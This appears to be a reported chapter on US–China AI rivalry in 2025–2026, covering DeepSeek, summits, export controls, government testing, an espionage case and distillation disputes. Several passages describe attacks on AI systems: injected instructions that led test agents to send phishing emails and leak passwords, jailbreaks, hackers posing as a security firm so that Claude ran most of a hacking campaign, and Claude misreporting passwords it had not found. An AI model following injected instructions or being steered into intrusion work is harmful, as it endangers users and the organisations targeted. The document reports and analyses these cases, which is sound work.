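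These figures estimate what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training runs. DeepSeek said in the V3 report that it had left out earlier research and trial experiments. The figures also exclude salaries and the price of any chips the company bought. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. If the reports were right, DeepSeek's total spending was not very different from that of an American developer.

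Although Amodei runs a competitor, he accepted the $6 million figure as the cost of one training run. He objected to people comparing it with everything American companies spent. By his account, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, and V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. On those numbers, DeepSeek trained its model several times more cheaply, which was impressive but ordinary in a field where costs fall every year.

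### The reaction in Washington

Investors reacted to the release a week later, on 27 January, with a sell-off that wiped about $600 billion from Nvidia's market value and $1 trillion from American stocks overall, according to *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025). President Trump, a week into his second term, called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. He also saw it as positive, because American companies might learn to build AI for less money. Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases.

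R1 made caution look riskier. While officials believed that the US was far ahead, they could ask its developers to spend time on safety without much fear of losing the lead. In April 2025 the bipartisan House Select Committee on China concluded that the lead was probably about three months rather than the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. That was at the low end of the estimates, but even Amodei's seven to ten months left little time for delay. R1 also gave critics of the chip controls a new argument. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to be efficient.

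The House Select Committee on China also called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), it accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, training on material unlawfully taken from American models and using more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, some perhaps obtained in breach of export controls. The data accusation concerns DeepSeek's own app and website. Running the downloaded weights on a private computer sends the company no data. The committee also wrote that DeepSeek manipulated more than 85% of responses to suppress content on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights, but that figure is plausible only for questions about those subjects.

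DeepSeek's success gave its founder, Liang Wenfeng, access to China's leaders. He attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release and another with Xi Jinping four weeks later. These meetings make it harder to treat DeepSeek as an ordinary private firm, but they do not show that the state directed its research.

### The Paris summit

France and India chaired the third AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French government renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs, energy and access for poorer countries. China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who was more senior than its representative at Bletchley.

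Sixty-one countries and regional bodies signed the AI Action Summit's final statement, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. China signed, but the US and Britain did not. An early copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also lists international bodies and private organisations as signatories. The only AI company on that list is Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and no frontier developer appears.

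The signatories promised to make AI open, ethical, safe and sustainable, and to help narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. They took note of the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but added no safety duties for developers. A footnote excluded military uses. Signing therefore required no concessions from China, and several of the aims resembled its own 2023 proposals.

The US gave no official reason for refusing, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. By contrast, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security.

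Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest explanation of the new American policy. According to Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, he said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him as saying "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry and criticised European rules in particular. He also warned that when a large company asked for safety regulation, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This warning applied to developers such as Anthropic, which had spent two years asking governments for oversight.

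When Vance discussed security, he focused on threats from other countries. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and spread propaganda, and he promised the administration would block such efforts, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He did not name China, but the reference was clear. The US, which had shared a stage with a Chinese minister at Bletchley 15 months earlier, was now using a summit speech to warn other countries about Beijing.

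Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to pay more attention to security risks and AI's effects on jobs, but the first item on his list was keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries. He asked for both more work on safety and a stronger American position against China, and saw no conflict between them.

Many signatories of the Seoul commitments published their safety frameworks in time for Paris, but CSIS noted that none presented them at the summit, where companies preferred to show off new products. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. None was Chinese, although three Chinese companies had signed the commitments by then.

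### What American developers told the White House

That spring, the Trump administration asked for advice on its planned AI strategy and received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited DeepSeek in support of their requests.

In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It compared the company to Huawei and warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to alter its models in ways that harmed users, for instance in power grids or other critical infrastructure. The warning was reasonable, because Chinese law gives the state wide powers over companies. The claim of state control was harder to support, because DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and OpenAI offered little evidence about who made DeepSeek's decisions.

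OpenAI also cited competition with China in a domestic dispute over copyright. It argued that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones could not. Publishers and authors were suing OpenAI over its training data at the time, so the company was asking the government to treat its own legal problem as a national security issue.

Anthropic's submission, a week earlier, focused on dangerous abilities. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered "most biological weaponization questions" in its tests, even when the requests were plainly malicious. Amodei had said in February that he did not think models like R1 were truly dangerous in this way yet, so the result was mainly a warning about later models. Anthropic expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It wanted the government to test American and foreign models for national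 security risks and to set up secure channels between developers and intelligence agencies.

Neither company made new talks with China one of its main recommendations, though both could have argued that R1 made talks more urgent because Washington could no longer control the most dangerous models by regulating only American firms. The government had asked how to maintain American leadership, and their answers fit that question.

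### Two national plans in July

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan. The two governments agreed on more of the technical work than was apparent from their speeches.

In the American plan, the administration accepted that experts often cannot explain why a frontier model produces a particular answer. It called for research on how models work and how to control them, tests of their usefulness in cyberattacks and making weapons, and better preparation for AI incidents. It also wanted laboratories that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers. Most of these proposals could have come from the Biden administration, but the White House treated safety mainly as a way to protect national security and make AI reliable enough to use, and it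 wanted to remove regulations that slowed developers.

The Chinese government also proposed testing systems for risk and managing the more dangerous ones more strictly. It wanted countries to develop ways to respond to emergencies and to share information about threats. The US and China agreed to a limited form of such sharing 14 months later. The Chinese plan gave less detail on how these measures would work, and it devoted more space to development and access for poorer countries than to catastrophic risks.

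The plans differed most on who should be in charge. China made the UN the main forum, and Li proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. The American administration saw international bodies as a source of burdensome rules and Chinese influence, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The administration hoped to set standards in practice by selling American chips, models and software to friendly countries as a package. Its plan included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China's plan did not name the US, although Li warned in Shanghai against letting AI become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

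The US government's plan included the testing that Anthropic had requested and the faster data-centre construction that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted. It also encouraged open-weight models, partly to give developers in other countries an alternative to Chinese ones. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models less than two weeks later, but it had been planning them since the spring, so DeepSeek's success is a more likely cause of the release than the plan.

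### How OpenAI and Anthropic closed their services

OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but Chinese developers had found ways to connect their own apps to its models. In June 2024 the company emailed them to say, with little explanation, that it would block traffic from unsupported countries beginning on 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu immediately offered free tokens and technical help to developers who switched to Chinese models.

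The block had large gaps. Microsoft, which could resell OpenAI's models, kept offering them to eligible business customers in China through its Azure cloud service. A Chinese-owned company registered abroad could also still sign up with OpenAI directly, because OpenAI restricted access by customers' location, not their ownership.

Anthropic's terms had already excluded customers in China, but Chinese groups could still buy Claude through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation subject to control from a country where it does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

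Under this test, a Singapore startup loses access if a Beijing company owns 60% of it, even through a holding company elsewhere. A 30% stake is below the ownership threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse the startup if it decided that the Chinese investor had control. The nationality of founders and staff does not matter. Later that month the US government applied a similar idea to its export blacklist in its rule on half-owned companies. It suspended that rule in November as part of the trade truce, while Anthropic kept its own in place.

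Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that Chinese groups would use Claude for military projects, or train competing models on its answers through distillation. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $5 billion, so it was giving up perhaps a few per cent of its sales, and rivals could pick up those customers. Accepting that loss is better evidence that Anthropic believed its arguments than a speech would be, although the rule also kept a useful tool from its Chinese competitors.

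Chinese developers again treated the closure as an opportunity. Z.ai offered to move Claude users to its own GLM-4.5 model at a much lower price. The bans probably slowed some Chinese programmers for a while, but they also gave Chinese developers customers and a reason to make their models easy to substitute for American ones.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, the US government's testing body, published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a May update of R1) and V3.1 on 19 benchmarks. It compared the results with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

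In CAISI's tests, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. GPT-5-mini also cost 35% less to use, on average, than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But DeepSeek had cut its prices by more than half the day before CAISI published its results, so the cost comparison was already out of date.

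The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In one set of tests, CAISI gave AI agents an ordinary task and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or gave away a user's passwords. In another set, CAISI made openly harmful requests, worded using a common jailbreaking technique to get past the models' safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests and the American models with 8%.

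CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones did. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so the bias came from training and not just from a filter on DeepSeek's website. Testing them this way also meant that CAISI could not check what DeepSeek does with its app users' data, the subject of one of Congress's main accusations.

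CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI therefore had an interest in finding weaknesses, and it chose the comparisons, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for that to explain. DeepSeek's own researchers admitted in the revised R1 paper that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives. This was unusually direct for a Chinese developer, but it came in a technical paper, not in a forum where foreign officials could have asked about it.

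### Anthropic's report of a Chinese espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it identified with "high confidence" as a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September, about ten days after it announced its rule on Chinese ownership. Such a rule stops companies that buy access openly but does little against users who hide their identity.

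The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. They told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests, and split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities.

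Anthropic based these findings on an internal investigation of its own records over about ten days, which no outsider could repeat. Security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical traces that defenders normally use to recognise an attacker and check who is responsible. Some doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic had suggested in its report, since the hackers used common tools and most of the attempts failed. Anthropic also corrected its claim that the attack involved thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. Yann LeCun of Meta accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

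China denied involvement and objected to accusations made without evidence. Governments rarely admit to espionage, so the denial does not settle much. The public evidence is good enough to accept that someone used Claude in a serious hacking campaign, since Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a misuse of its own product. The evidence of who was responsible is much weaker. Attribution to a state usually depends on intelligence that companies and governments keep secret, and other countries had to take the word of Anthropic, which had just called for tougher policies on China.

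The episode also created a practical problem for the two governments. A developer in San Francisco had discovered what it believed was a Chinese state operation and told the victims, the US authorities and then the public, but there was no agreed way to raise the matter with Beijing except as an accusation.

### The Security Council in September 2025

South Korea held the Security Council's presidency in September, and South Korean President Lee Jae-myung chaired a debate on AI on the 24th, six days before CAISI published its results. The Council had heard from someone at Anthropic in 2023 and someone at Meta in 2024. This time the outside experts were two university scientists, Yoshua Bengio, one of the conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Yejin Choi of Stanford.

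In the United Nations transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio said that AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to build systems that would reliably follow instructions. He wanted governments to agree on red lines and invest in software and hardware to verify that others kept to them, because countries may not trust each other. Choi was more concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries built all the leading models. She argued for smaller models that need less data and computing power, so that more countries could take part.

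China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that AI must stay under human control and that major powers should be careful with its military uses. He wanted the Security Council to pay attention to the possible misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. Ma also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to Biden officials' phrase for their technology controls. The ministry left that remark out of its summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), but kept his general criticism of protectionism.

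Michael Kratsios, speaking for the US, agreed that misuse of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states. But he listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said stood in the way of progress, less than two hours after Bengio had asked the Council to plan for it. In 2023 China's ambassador had called for a pause button for AI, and the US representative had defended human rights. By 2025 China was closer than the US to the scientists' position on loss of control, at least in its speeches, though American developers still published far more about that danger than Chinese ones.

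Several smaller countries wanted more discussion of the companies. Panama's foreign minister said that private developers could not keep escaping public scrutiny, and Sierra Leone's wanted a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and firms. The developers had no speaker in the debate and did not respond to these complaints.

The next day the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the General Assembly had approved by consensus in August. The US government stayed away, but Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about helping poorer countries catch up and investing in their infrastructure, which would also bring Microsoft business. Meta encouraged other governments to follow America's AI Action Plan.

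## Accusations of model copying and the dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In September 2025, Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, partly to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Five months later, it accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House made a similar accusation in April 2026, as did three US security agencies in September. Between those two accusations, American companies disagreed over whether the US government should restrict Chinese open-weight models.

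### How distillation works

According to Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, Geoffrey Hinton's research group described distillation in 2015. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then adjusts the parameters of a weaker model, called the student, until it answers in a similar way.

A developer that owns the teacher can copy more than its words. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and everything else 2%. Training then reduces the student's loss:

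loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The sum covers all possible next tokens, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. An outside customer usually sees only the word "Canberra". The teacher's probability then counts as 1 for that word and 0 for all others, so the loss is −log of the student's probability for "Canberra". That single word doesn't show that Sydney was the teacher's most likely mistake, so the student's developer has to collect more answers to make up for the missing information.

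Answers that include reasoning are especially valuable, so companies usually hide most of a model's reasoning from customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes ways around this. A customer can ask the teacher to solve a hard problem step by step, or to correct a draft chain of reasoning. The customer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on problems that a computer program could check, but the teacher's grade can serve as the reward for work that no program can reliably grade, such as essays.

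Developers routinely distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained six small models on R1's output. Many open-weight licences also allow distillation. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a rival that does this breaks its contract. American officials often call it theft, but that is more a political description than an established legal one. LawAI doubts that trade-secret law covers mass distillation, because the distiller receives the same kind of answers as any other customer.

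Distillation helps with some skills more than others. According to the newsletter Interconnects, a lab can use it to improve quickly in an area where it has no training process of its own, but most distillation is more mundane, such as using a good model to clean up existing data. Some Chinese labs turn to distillation because the training data sold in China is poor, according to the blog Interconnected. The developer of the student model does not get the teacher's parameters and still needs chips for training.

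Safety training may not carry over when one model is distilled from another. Someone copying a model's coding skills collects working programs rather than refusals to write malware, so the student model sees few refusals. The Forum wrote that distilled models learn "little, if any" of the original's safety training, but gave no data. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with far more harmful requests than American models did. That fits the theory, but the reason could instead be that DeepSeek spent less on safety. Developers can also include refusals in the training data or add safety training afterwards, so distillation doesn't force them to release an unsafe model.

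### The first accusations

In early 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of output from American models to build R1, Claw Times reported. The House Select Committee on China called unlawful copying "highly likely" in its April report on DeepSeek, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. OpenAI later told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reported.

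DeepSeek responded to part of the copying accusation in its revised R1 paper of September 2025. It said it had trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its own model might have learned from them indirectly. This explanation is plausible, since ChatGPT's answers were common online by 2024, but it covers only the first stage of training.

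Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai developer MiniMax.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Account data led to specific researchers |
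| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Account data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools | Account and network data, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic said that Moonshot used hundreds of the 24,000 accounts but did not break down the rest by company. The developers bought access from resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

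The three developers' totals of exchanges with Claude differ too much to support a single conclusion. DeepSeek trained its six small models on about 800,000 examples from R1, so its 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have helped with a few skills but can't account for its overall progress. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have contributed much more. Interconnects also suggested that the effects of the three campaigns varied widely.

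According to Gupta, a technology blogger, Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 accounts in 44 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic says it can spot such campaigns because many accounts send near-identical requests about the same narrow skill, but outsiders cannot check this without the account records.

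Anthropic also used its findings to defend export controls. It argued that Chinese progress did not prove the controls had failed, because that progress had depended "in significant part" on American models. The argument suited Anthropic, which had lobbied for tighter controls, but the company's evidence about the accounts was specific enough to take seriously.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House memo

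OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share knowledge about AI safety. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.

On the same day as Anthropic's accusations, the Forum published its brief on distillation, which presented the practice as a safety problem and did not mention China. Six weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors' distillation attempts. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think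 tank, described the same news as an announcement by the companies.

The new work did not require new rules, because the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines threats to include unauthorised access to models, which covers fraudulent accounts. But members that had promised to warn each other about dangerous models were now also protecting their sales. American officials estimated that distillation cost American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

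On 23 April, three weeks before President Trump visited Beijing, his science adviser Michael Kratsios accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to ASIS International, Kratsios warned in a memo that these groups could remove security protections and sell models that seemed comparable to American ones on selected tests. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The White House promised to share its information with American developers, and the State Department began raising the issue with other governments.

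### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model so far. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, including programming, and cost much less to use than its American rivals, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Demand was so high that Moonshot soon ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new users.

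Kratsios wrote on X on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also accused it of buying servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and using more of these chips in Thailand. The purchase would have broken American export rules, but at the time Chinese companies could generally legally rent chips abroad.

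Some public evidence supported the claim about Fable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3 learned from text Claude had generated, but it doesn't show how Moonshot obtained that text, because a model can also learn to do this from Claude conversations that people post online. Other researchers complained that officials had offered no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

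Administration officials then discussed going much further, with sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Commerce Department had already drafted rules on Chinese open models in summer 2025, before K3, but advisers who wanted less regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

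On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared an open letter that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Meta and Microsoft signed it, and Google and OpenAI joined later. PPC Land counted 77 organisations among the signatories. Anthropic was the best-known company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The signatories argued that open models improved safety and cybersecurity, but most also had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, pointed out that anyone who runs an open model needs chips, which Nvidia sells. Nvidia may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Replit, a coding company that also signed, builds on other developers'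 models and wanted lower prices.

OpenAI's position was less clear. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". But the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Both companies were losing business to cheaper Chinese models and planned to go public. OpenAI also had a reason to oppose a ban, because a government that could block Chinese models might interfere more with American ones. OpenAI had already worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

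Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July, writing that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals or the Chinese army. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus while a vaccine campaign would take years.

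This statement doesn't necessarily contradict the report of private lobbying, because sanctions on Moonshot for distillation would be both an action against distillation, as in Amodei's plan, and a restriction on a Chinese rival, as in the newspaper's account. Anthropic declined to comment on the report, so it remains unclear how its public and private positions differ.

The administration backed away from a ban after the industry objected. On 4 August officials also told American developers that the government's new voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Amodei had asked for them to be covered. CAISI could still test Chinese models after release, as it did with K3, but by then anyone could have downloaded them.

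### The advisory of 8 September

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published their accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), about two weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington. They named six developers and called distillation the "critical core" of the developers' work. The agencies wrote that the six had together extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

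| Developer | Period given | American models allegedly copied | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Train Kimi K3 and K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Improve Qwen's coding and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Improve M2's reasoning and coding |
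| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and versions of GPT-5 | Improve Step 4's coding and agent work |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Develop step-by-step reasoning |

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is the source for the entry on Z.ai's purpose. The agencies also alleged that the developers shared premium subscriptions among teams, bought access from resellers known as "transfer stations" and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

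The details are less reliable than they appear. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out that February, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so DeepSeek could not have used any of them to train the original versions of V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later updates, but Sonnet 4.5 also falls outside the period they gave. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a licence that allows this use, and one Google image model appears under two names.

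The advisory also cites MiniMax's 24-hour switch and DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning, but Anthropic had already reported both in February, so they may not be independent confirmation. Together, the companies' records and the government's statements make large-scale distillation very likely. They do not establish that distillation was the core of all six developers' work, because none of the figures show how much it improved each model.

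The agencies made an even weaker claim about the Chinese government, that it was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld noted that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the government had ordered or coordinated them. Accusing the government of knowing about the campaigns is much less serious than accusing it of directing them, and such knowledge would not be surprising, since the country's leading developers meet senior officials.

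On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because Chinese developers distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Amodei had similarly written in July that distillation could bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. That is true of a developer that only copies, but one that learns from several American models and then improves its own by trial and error has no such fixed limit.

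### China's reply and the charge of double standards

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and said distillation was a neutral technique that companies everywhere used, in a statement translated in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry also called American companies' geographical restrictions unfair and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese developers.

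The ministry also accused the US of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models. The comparison is weak, since American developers forbid the use they complain about, while Chinese developers generally publish their models under licences that allow others to build on them. Companies can therefore learn from models such as Kimi and Qwen without creating thousands of false accounts.

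A stronger objection is that American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that they face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations over unauthorised copying. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the US would lose to China if its developers could not train on copyrighted work. It is awkward to defend that freedom while calling it theft when a competitor trains a model on ChatGPT's answers.

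In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train Claude on books it had bought, but could not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The same reasoning suggests that the false accounts are a better basis for complaint against Moonshot and MiniMax than the training itself. But the ruling also makes it harder for Anthropic to treat improper copying as a peculiarly Chinese habit.

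### American users of Chinese models

American companies kept adopting Chinese models while officials argued about how Chinese developers had built them. On 20 November, after a seven-month investigation, Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published a report on the practice. Airbnb told them it used Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its own model on Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families.

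Price was a major reason. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). But the savings are smaller if the cheaper model needs more tokens or more attempts. The chairs also cited OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60% of the tokens in its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, so the Chinese share was between 30% and 60%. The chairs noted that this figure leaves out companies that run downloaded models themselves. It also leaves out large customers that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is a poor measure of the whole market.

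The chairs wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also proposed more support for American open-weight models. Uren found their account of the security risks "handwavy", because they warned of dangers that ordinary tests might miss but did not show that these were more common in Chinese models. DoorDash told the committees that it treated models' outputs as untrusted and checked the models' files before using them. Dependence on cheap foreign models is a more convincing worry, and American developers could reduce that dependence by offering good open models.

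The United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models in late November 2026. The Department of Homeland Security had excluded DeepSeek from civilian federal systems. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not put Chinese makers of open models on its export blacklist over distillation. In November officials were considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted that Washington would not forbid use of the models but would create enough legal uncertainty to deter regulated businesses from using them.

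### How the dispute affected safety talks

The accusations did not stop the two governments from talking. Trump went to Beijing after the April memo. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but repeated its offer of official talks on AI in the same statement, and the two governments agreed on their incident channel later that month. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggested that the approaching talks explained the timing of the advisory. If so, American officials were using the accusation to strengthen their position before negotiations.

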